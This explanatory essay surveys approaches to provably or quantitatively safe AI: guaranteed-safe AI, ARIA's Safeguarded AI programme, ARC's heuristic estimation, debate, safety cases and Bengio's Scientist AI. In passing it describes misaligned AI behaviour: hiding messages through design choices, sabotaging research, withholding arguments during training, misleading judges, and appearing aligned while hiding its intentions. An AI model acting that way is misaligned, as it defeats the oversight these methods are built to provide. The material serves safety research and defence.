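Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write code and prove that it meets a specification, while people keep control of the specification and the proof checker. Hardware would enforce the requirement for a proof. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA, and release it from drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this would control even a superintelligence, because "it can't do what's provably impossible".

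No AI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof that 7 is even or get a sound checker to accept an invalid proof. But a theorem about a machine rules out only what is impossible in the model of that machine. For example, an attacker can sometimes flip bits in one row of a memory chip by repeatedly reading a neighbouring row, though no program is supposed to be able to do this. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses like this one. To prevent such attacks, Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs to the hardware and add sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's secret keys. That would stop many attacks, but a proof about the sensors also needs a physical model, which may leave something out.

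*Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* uses Gödel's completeness theorem to argue for the "only" in its subtitle. The theorem, a different result from the one behind Löb's theorem, shows that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find.

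This argument works for a computer that the axioms describe completely. Axioms about a city or a human body are bound to be less complete, so there may be no proof simply because the axioms allow events that never happen. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. The argument is a good reason to want proofs when facing a very capable opponent, but a system without a proof may still have no flaw the opponent could use.

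Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to learn a skill as a neural network and then rewrite the skill as ordinary code for verification, because they consider networks far too messy to verify easily. They argue that little would be lost, since networks are better than ordinary programs at learning but not at running what they have learned. This is more plausible for sorting a list, where a short program exists, than for conversation, which seems to require an enormous number of small facts. A program containing all those facts might be as hard to verify as the network. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI may need to be as capable as a person before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late.

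### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI to remain a black box. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components. The world model describes the system's surroundings, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier uses the world model to establish how well the system meets the specification.

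Proponents of guaranteed safe AI base their case for going beyond testing partly on the history of bridges. They say that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of structures has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows how valuable theory can be, but engineers developed some of that theory by studying bridges that had fallen.

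In the formal definition, the AI is a policy π, a rule that gives probabilities for the next action given everything the system has observed and done. The world model m takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the pair (π, m), such as the probability of a blackout. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

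The model returns a set of distributions rather than a single one because some kinds of uncertainty have no agreed probability. Engineers may know how often a transformer fails but not what a saboteur will do. The model can then list a range of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the proof must hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, since nobody can predict it exactly. A wide range is more likely to include what people actually do, but it makes the system more cautious, and a car that must be provably safe whatever pedestrians do may be unable to drive. A wide range also makes the proof harder to find.

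Each component can be more or less rigorous, and the framework grades them on separate scales:

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 4: logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything people might want in every context |
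| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated tests that use the system's internal states to look for failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A system can mix levels, for example by using a very rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its users. A middle level can have a serious weakness that is easy to miss. At level 4 of the specification scale, a neural network might classify which physical states count as "injured". A proof that a robot will almost never cause such a state is then only as reliable as the network's classifications.

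For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues require at least level 8 on the verifier scale, where the size of the verifier's possible error is known. But their definition of "guaranteed safe" also includes weaker results that are not formal guarantees in the strict sense. One is an estimate that is sure to become accurate if the verifier runs for long enough, with no limit on its error in the meantime. An operator deciding today whether to switch a system on cannot rely on such an estimate.

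Critics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough for these proofs to establish much. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

### A power-grid controller

Dalrymple (2024) suggested balancing electricity grids as one early use in *Safeguarded AI*. Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning might help, but the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project reports that a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting them.

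In a hypothetical example, a small island's power grid runs at 50 Hz. The frequency falls when customers use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. Every second, a small neural network sets how much power a large battery adds or absorbs. The figures that follow are invented to show how the components fit together.

The specification might require that the grid's frequency have at most a one-in-10,000 chance each day of leaving the range from 49.5 to 50.5 Hz. A controller might meet this requirement by disconnecting all its customers, just as a pump can stay within its dose limit by delivering nothing, so the specification must also limit disconnections.

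The specification also has to define which disconnections count as harm. Suppose the controller cuts off one street to prevent a blackout across the island. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting definition, in which an action harms people if it leaves them below some normal level of well-being and a different action would have left them better off. The controller harmed the street's residents under this definition, because it could have cut off another street. Dalrymple's thesis gives an example of a specification that counts harm only to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The controller harmed nobody by that standard, since the residents would have lost power anyway. People have to choose between such definitions before anyone can start on a proof.

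The world model describes how the frequency changes from one second to the next. Let x be the difference between the frequency and 50 Hz at the start of a second. The network reads x and makes a correction u(x). Changes in demand then move the frequency by an amount w, so the next difference is x + u(x) + w. After studying the island's equipment, engineers conclude that w is never more than 0.1 Hz in either direction. They make no assumption about which value in that range will occur.

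The frequency will stay within its limits if a difference of at most 0.4 Hz is always followed by one of at most 0.4 Hz. This is the same kind of induction as in the pump's proof. Since w adds at most 0.1, the verifier only needs to show that x + u(x) always lies between −0.3 and 0.3. It cannot try all the infinitely many values of x, but it can calculate from the network's weights how fast the output can change.

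If x + u(x) changes at most twice as fast as x, 81 tests are enough. The verifier tries values of x from −0.4 to 0.4, spaced 0.01 apart. Any other x in that range is within 0.005 of a tested value, so its result is within 0.01 of a tested result. If all 81 results lie between −0.29 and 0.29, then every x gives a result between −0.3 and 0.3. This proof doesn't require anyone to understand why the network chooses the corrections it does. But if the network had ten inputs instead of one, the same method would need 81^10 tests, or about 10^19.

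The model is also too simple, because a generator sometimes fails and causes a much larger drop. If engineers know how likely this is, the verifier can use a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. One kind of certificate assigns a danger score to every state of the grid. The score is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the frequency is outside its limits. From any state within the limits, the score rises by at most a tiny amount c per second on average.

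If the score starts at V, the probability of leaving the limits within n seconds is at most V + cn. Any higher probability would mean that the average score had risen by more than c per second. If V is 0.00001 and c is one in 10 billion, the risk over the 86,400 seconds of a day is at most 0.0000186, or about one in 54,000, which meets the specification. In the programme's 2026 thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann proposes training neural networks to serve as certificates of this kind. A network that gives bad scores will fail the check, so it does no harm.

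The guarantee depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If a proof covers n steps and the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, the system will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, the chance that the guarantee does not apply reaches 8% over a day, which makes the certificate's figure of one in 54,000 almost irrelevant.

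The island's specification requires ε to be below about one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this from records alone would take 3 billion seconds, or about 95 years, without an error. Engineers can also draw on physics, which is a large advantage over testing a black box. Even so, some of the difficulty of testing the controller has shifted to testing the model.

For this reason the controller needs a monitor and a backup. The monitor compares each change in frequency with the model's prediction, and switches to the backup if w exceeds 0.1 Hz. The backup might be a simple rule that runs the battery at full power and disconnects factories that have agreed to it. It is more expensive, but engineers can prove that it works under weaker assumptions.

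Suppose the backup can keep the frequency within its limits starting from any difference of up to 0.45 Hz. The main controller always brings the difference within 0.3 Hz before the next disturbance, so the backup can take over after a shock of up to 0.15 Hz, which is 50% larger than the model allows. A shock of 0.3 Hz could push the frequency past its limits before the backup acts.

Real grids already have fallbacks. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British power line and two large generators failed almost together. The operator held enough reserve to cover the loss of its largest single source of power, but not several losses at once. Automatic switches disconnected about a million customers, which kept the rest of the grid running.

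### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research funder ARIA put £59 million into a programme to develop this approach, wanting AI to have quantitative guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within agreed limits. Existing general-purpose models would help experts write the world model and specification, search for certificates, and train a controller that was easy to verify. ARIA would demonstrate the result in at least one area, such as grids, supply chains or clinical trials.

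Dalrymple also hoped that the demonstration would change how companies and governments develop AI. He modelled their choice as a game in which each could race ahead or agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees until the most dangerous period was over. By his estimate, they expected such systems to take 30 years of research and earn only 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI, so they had no incentive to agree. If a successful programme changed their expectations to 13 years and 6%, each would do best to join as long as the others did. Rivals could also check each other's certificates without trusting each other, which Dalrymple and colleagues compare to the inspections that made nuclear treaties possible.

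The programme had three strands: tools, machine learning and applications. In June 2025 ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), invited organisations to apply for a single £18 million grant to do the machine-learning work. Five months later ARIA cancelled the competition. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the money to the tools strand.

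ARIA then dropped its plan for a second round of applications in physical systems, although existing projects could finish. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme had relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and rapid progress had proved this wrong. ARIA had wanted to show that a gatekeeper was much safer than releasing a general-purpose chatbot, but people already had access to such chatbots by then.

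In spring 2026 Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, and stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes the handover as normal for directors on fixed terms. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She therefore aimed to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity, where AI was making attacks easier. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software, including parts of a helicopter's control system, could withstand determined attackers.

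ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Its *Safeguarded AI* funding page calls for further projects in which teams work in eight-week cycles and a separate team attacks each verified system. Dalrymple correctly expected general-purpose models to become much better at formal verification. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

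ARIA changed course because it decided that the world was unlikely to agree to use AI only through gatekeepers, and that general models were improving so fast that it no longer needed to pay for specialised ones. It did not find that certificates fail or that grids are too complicated to model, so its decision is much stronger evidence about the strategy than about the method. The rapid improvement of general models is encouraging for people who want AI to write proofs.

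The hardest part of the method, an audited model of a physical system and the people who use it, no longer has a planned demonstration. Software is an easier test because programs follow rules that people wrote and some security properties are simple to state exactly. Even if all eight cybersecurity projects succeed, researchers will not know whether the approach works for a national grid or a hospital.

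### Dalrymple's change of view

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that the programme was meant to treat unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", which is useful inside a well-engineered container, and was never meant to prove that an AI is safe. The AI works inside the container, and people take out only products with checked proofs. This is a fair account of how the programme treated the largest models, but the 2024 thesis did call for proofs about one kind of AI, the networks that would control a grid or another physical system.

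One product he has in mind is an automated factory that can make only protective masks. The proof would show that the factory's robots cannot make anything else, such as drones, and would not have to predict the course of an epidemic.

A correct design might still contain something its users did not ask for. If 1,024 masks meet the specification, an AI can send a ten-bit message to the outside world through its choice of mask. Dalrymple would add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape, so that only one design is best. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the best, so its only choice would be whether to answer. He estimates that tasks with unique answers of this kind account for 5% to 12% of GDP, which is a lot of useful work but far less than unrestricted AI could do.

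Dalrymple still thinks this is technically possible, but he no longer expects everyone with enough computing power to agree to work this way, as he had assumed from 2022 to 2025. One reason is a Reuters report about a Chinese project to develop the advanced chip-making machines that China cannot buy, which he thinks makes an agreement to slow down unrealistic. In 2022 he expected the research to take five to ten years, but he now thinks it would already have to be ready to prevent the release of a dangerous superintelligence.

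He expects some AIs to go rogue but many others to be aligned. In his new plan, the aligned AIs use the programme's tools to prove things to one another so that they can work together against the rogue ones. The proofs would serve much the same purpose as in the 2024 plan, but they would help AIs, rather than governments, to cooperate.

This plan needs aligned AIs to begin with, and Dalrymple's confidence that they will exist comes from conversations with models and from experiments, not from proofs. For years he questioned each new language model to see whether it was becoming wise. He thought none was until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seemed to him to be heading in the right direction. He now puts the chance of doom below 5%. He also cites experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it praise Hitler. He takes this to mean that models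 represent good and evil along a single direction, so training a model in one virtue should strengthen the others.

Dalrymple calls his evidence from talking to models "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous", that he cannot transfer it to anyone else, and urges people to try it. This is weak evidence by the standard he set in 2024, when he wrote that an evaluation that finds no problem gives very little confidence that none will appear under different prompts. His conversations are a less systematic kind of evaluation, and a model trained on human writing might sound wise without acting wisely. The insecure-code experiments are better evidence because other researchers can repeat them, but they also show that a narrow fault in training can damage a model's behaviour much more widely.

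If his optimism is wrong, the proofs keep their value, because they don't depend on trusting the AI that wrote them. The coalition is much more vulnerable, because an AI that only seemed aligned could join it and supply valid proofs about its software while hiding its intentions.

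## Rigorous assurance short of complete proof

Proofs about a power grid or a factory need a mathematical model of the physical world, and people may not have good enough models in time. Some researchers want theory to support safety claims but don't expect a complete proof. Some of them develop estimates they are prepared to revise, while others prove theorems about an idealised form of training and rely on experiments to test whether real training is similar enough.

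### Estimating behaviour from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, studies heuristic arguments. In a heuristic argument, as in a proof, researchers reason from how a system works, but they may assume that two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) illustrate this with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

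Suppose someone wants to estimate how many twin primes there are below a million. There are 78,498 primes in that range, so a random number has a 7.85% chance of being prime. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 0.0785² × 1,000,000, or 6,162, pairs. But almost every prime is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This raises the estimate to 12,324. Since x is not a multiple of 3 either, x + 2 has a one-half chance of not being a multiple of 3, compared with two-thirds for a random number, and the estimate falls to 9,243. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring it to 8,136. The true number is 8,169.

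The method does not show that the list of corrections is complete. Christiano and colleagues point out that the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x, until someone notices that one of the two numbers is always even. A proof has to rule out every such surprise, so it is usually much harder to find.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a general program that takes a question and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They listed six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and knew of no program with all six. They also expected valid arguments to make some estimates worse. The first correction above, for example, turned an estimate that was 2,007 too low into one that was 4,155 too high. Someone who chose which arguments to submit could therefore skew the program's estimates without submitting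 a false argument.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* applies the idea to rare disasters. Suppose an AI's output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million. If a researcher then finds that two of the conditions always occur together because they have the same cause, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹², a million times higher. If all three always occur together, it rises to one in a million. Three monitors with a shared blind spot cause the same kind of error, and a heuristic argument gives no upper limit on its size.

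ARC requires that an estimate never assume a model's behaviour on new inputs will resemble its behaviour on inputs already tried, a precaution that ordinary testing lacks. If a model outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, a tester concludes that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC's estimator would count those hundred cases but would not change its estimate for other inputs without a structural reason. This precaution makes sense for a model that may have learned to behave well when people are watching.

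### ARC's results and odds

ARC first tried such methods on small language models. They beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, according to the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, but the team then moved to simpler networks that it could analyse mathematically. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. The method starts with inputs that follow a bell curve and works out how each layer changes the distribution. For example, if a unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative numbers with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method also tracks correlations between units and departures from the bell curve.

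Wu and colleagues proved that, for random networks of a fixed depth, their best method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of units in each layer. The result holds on average over random weights, when n is large and the desired accuracy is high. In tests with 256 units per layer, the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

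The results on rare events matter more for safety. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 test runs. That many test runs would have had only a 1% chance of producing such an event.

All these networks had random weights, so they did nothing useful. Training creates connections between units that the method does not assume and may leave out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

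The Alignment Research Center (ARC) eventually hopes to estimate a model's chance of causing a catastrophe and train the model to reduce it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. It also says ARC has recently spent very little time deciding what the AI should be aligned to. If the program that labels outputs as catastrophic can be fooled, an accurate estimate of how often it applies that label will be of little use.

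Still, ARC has a benchmark that MIRI's theories of ideal reasoning lacked, since anyone can check whether a method beats sampling for the same amount of computing. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who is leading the organisation again, considers it very likely that every surprising behaviour of a network has an explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within a year.

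### Debate before a weaker judge

Training on human approval stops working when people cannot tell whether an answer is right. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed letting two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a human judge. For example, one AI writes a large change to a program and the other says a certain function will return the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to a single fact, such as which version of a library the program uses, and the judge only has to check that.

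The 2018 proposal included a theorem that honest debaters can win, but the theorem assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. An honest debater with realistic limits can lose to an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can quickly establish that x is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which one to challenge.

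*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, says how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice gains nothing on average by disputing this, because she does not know where the factor is either.

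Their theorem shows that an honest Alice can expect a positive score whatever Bob does, as long as she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. It also shows that if Alice is often wrong, Bob can keep her average score low using computing power comparable to hers, even when those conditions fail. An unstable argument may therefore lose even if it is true, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

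To see what stability means, suppose that 60 of 90 studies found that a drug works. Fifteen of the 60 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of 15 or more errors is at most 4%, even if the errors are correlated. The conclusion's chance of error is at most four times that of each study, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues write as ρ = 4. A chain of 60 steps that are all essential has ρ = 60, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make its conclusion wrong 60% of the time. Debate is therefore better suited to questions that people settle by weighing a lot of evidence than to questions that depend on one long chain of reasoning.

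The guarantee can be weak. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average of only 1/256 of a point, though a single round can be worth a whole point. The upper bound on the computing power Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Trained debaters might do much better than these worst-case figures, but only experiments can show whether they do.

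The original theorem was also wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error. Even the corrected theorem describes which strategies win, not which ones training will find. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that debate research should therefore centre on learning.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debates helped human judges but not weaker AI judges. This is a problem for developers, because training involves far more debates than people could judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained with debate were less likely to score well by unintended means than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. But in a similar experiment by other researchers,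 the AI that criticised answers learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show in addition to a theorem. Its example is an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. To prevent this, the developer trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

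The safety case depends on four claims:

| Claim | Support | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | A proof that good players with realistic computing power exist, and signs that training has levelled off | Evidence that the agent is not avoiding some winning strategies |
| An agent that plays well is nearly always right | A theorem about the rules of the debate | Evidence that the judges are accurate and the arguments stable |
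| The agent stays honest in use | Continued training on debates about its work | A check that retraining happens often enough |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Isolation, regular resets and repeated checks of each paper | A limit on the harm from errors that the agent coordinates |

The gap in the first row is the most serious. A model might deliberately avoid some good arguments to hide them from people, so that training never reinforces them. One proposed test is to train Bob further while leaving Alice unchanged. If her score then falls sharply, the two had not been playing their best. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas like this, but say nobody currently knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

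An average error rate can also hide a dangerous pattern. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 steps between resets, 1% of its steps are wrong, and sabotage would take 50 wrong steps. The average run contains ten errors, but an agent could have that average by making no errors in four runs out of five and 50 in the fifth, enough for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues assume that any errors will do as much harm as possible, so safety depends heavily on how well the isolation and resets limit the damage.

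They do not think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind yet. Their main version also excludes work in which a single mistake could be catastrophic, because retraining afterwards would be too late. It could help with automated research but would not get developers past the first critical try.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for using alignment safety cases mostly to justify a model after building it. In established industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A safety case that starts after the model is built can stop a release, but it has much less influence on the design.

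### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, would prefer to build an AI that has no goals of its own. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One suggests theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by weighing those theories. It resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, but it produces probabilities instead of plans. It could also act as a safeguard on an ordinary agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

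Averaging risk over theories can be misleading. Suppose a theory with a 98% probability implies that an action is harmless, and one with a 2% probability implies that it will certainly kill someone. The average risk is 2%, but the true risk is either zero or 100%, depending on which theory is correct. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues therefore studied limits based on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

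The reasoning relies on a limit to how often evidence can mislead. If the true theory starts with a probability of 10%, there is at most a 1% chance that the evidence will ever push that probability below 0.1%, a hundredth of its starting value. Suppose a guard blocks every action that is too dangerous according to at least one theory with a probability of 0.1% or more. There is then at least a 99% chance that the guard never allows an action that is too dangerous according to the true theory.

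This argument doesn't require people to write and audit a model of the world in advance, but the true theory must be among those the system considers. The system must also calculate the probabilities correctly, and a large neural network can only approximate them. Someone still has to define harm. The guard may be too cautious to use, because a bizarre theory with a probability of 0.1% can be enough to block any action. Bengio's group has to find out by experiment whether a trained network can approximate the probabilities closely enough, and whether the resulting guard permits enough useful work.

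### Resolution's search for obstacles

In 2026 Irving left the UK AI Security Institute and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders think AI developers would ideally have a proof of safety before building superintelligence, but will probably have to "settle well short of this ideal". The founders want better reasons for expecting a model that behaves well in training to behave well elsewhere.

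In an interview with Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving gave an example of how this can fail. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. When the team then trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

One of Resolution's aims is to prove asymptotic guarantees, which show that the risk from a training method becomes tolerably low with enough data and training time. Researchers have proved such results for some simpler learning algorithms, but Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks. It plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. This may well improve training, but developers often cannot tell from an asymptotic guarantee how much training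 is enough, or how much protection remains when the assumptions are only roughly true.

Because no single approach seems likely to succeed, Resolution will pursue several, including debate, ARC's heuristic arguments and theories of how neural networks learn. Each can fill gaps in the others. For example, a theorem that honesty wins a debate is little help if training never reaches honest strategies, and a theory of learning might show whether training reaches them.

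Irving told Reed that theory would also be useful if it showed that a method fails. A developer could then abandon the method, or a government would have a stronger reason to slow AI development. This would be especially useful if the method failed only after AI had surpassed its human supervisors, since experiments on today's models might miss the failure. The discovery of obfuscated arguments, for example, exposed a weakness in the original form of debate and led researchers to design better rules.

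### What regulators and laws require

Some industries set numerical limits on risk. For large passenger aircraft, American and European regulators expect a catastrophic failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator wants the risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be below one in 100,000 a year at each site, and ideally below one in 10 million.

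Engineers mostly calculate these figures from the failure rates of parts. The calculations can go badly wrong if parts that seem independent fail together, as most of the backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant did when a tsunami flooded them in 2011. Aviation regulators do not normally ask for a failure probability for software, because testing could not establish one low enough. Instead they require a disciplined process. Developers must trace the code to written requirements, and for the most critical software their tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome. They may use formal proofs in place of some tests. In practice, this is closer to requiring exact engineering than to requiring proof of safety.

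Current American AI laws require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but the law sets no maximum probability for such an incident and lets each company choose its own thresholds. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require a company to prove that a model is safe.

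New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It also requires developers to publish frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition would have been a real safety standard, though it would not have required proof. Later amendments replaced it with duties closer to California's.

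Illinois goes further on audits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An audit can reveal that a company is not doing what it promised, but it does not require a mathematical guarantee and cannot make up for a weak promise.

These laws could still give a voluntary commitment some legal force. Buhl and colleagues note that several AI companies have promised safety cases or similar documents for their most capable future systems. If a company puts such a promise in its published framework, California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. But the company can remove the promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

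## Whether safety can be specified and the world modelled

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that people will not have good enough specifications and world models in time for the dangers that matter most. He was answering the proposals of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues. One of his main examples was a machine that makes DNA to order.

### The DNA synthesiser

Dickson's starting point is that proofs are about symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA engineers used a verification tool on its onboard software. The tool could rule out certain faults in the code, but not a defective transistor or a failure during the descent. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would then cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

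Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does inside a human body. The leading simulation Dickson found, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm. He considered disinformation even harder, because a chatbot's developer cannot know who will repeat an answer or where, and even a true statement can mislead people when taken out of context.

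A perfect model would also need data about the particular body being modelled. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs, but much less with models and measurements. Experts had already spent millions of hours on those, so he doubted that AI at the level of a human expert would change much, and he thought a far more capable AI would come too late to help. He was right about proofs, which AI has become very good at. But he underrated what a million expert-level AIs could do for models and measurements in a year, although they would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to fall ill.

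His last objection is that a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine they receive matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect it at all. He concluded that people can at best get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour, over short periods. An estimate that a synthesiser makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less useful than a guarantee that it never will.

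This is a strong case against proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, but it does not apply equally to every physical system. Engineers don't need to simulate a bridge atom by atom, because small errors in the model usually cause small errors in the predicted load, which they can cover with a margin. The island's grid model included such a margin by allowing any disturbance of up to 0.1 Hz. Biologists have no comparable margin for viruses, since changing a few letters of a genome can determine whether a virus infects people.

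### Omohundro's reply

In his answer to Dickson, Omohundro also argued that the world's roughly five million bridges rarely fall because engineers have reliable rules and know when those rules apply. A proof assistant could confirm that an AI's design follows every rule, and anyone could check the result. Another participant objected that the rules protect against honest mistakes, but someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could look for a design that obeys all the rules and collapses anyway. This is a serious problem for a proposal that relies on designs from untrustworthy AI.

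Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary. He wanted proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. Someone still has to specify the class, and an attacker may do something the class doesn't cover.

He made a better argument about testing. Tests can give a fair estimate of how often a system fails in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for strange inputs that make it fail, and only a proof can rule out such inputs.

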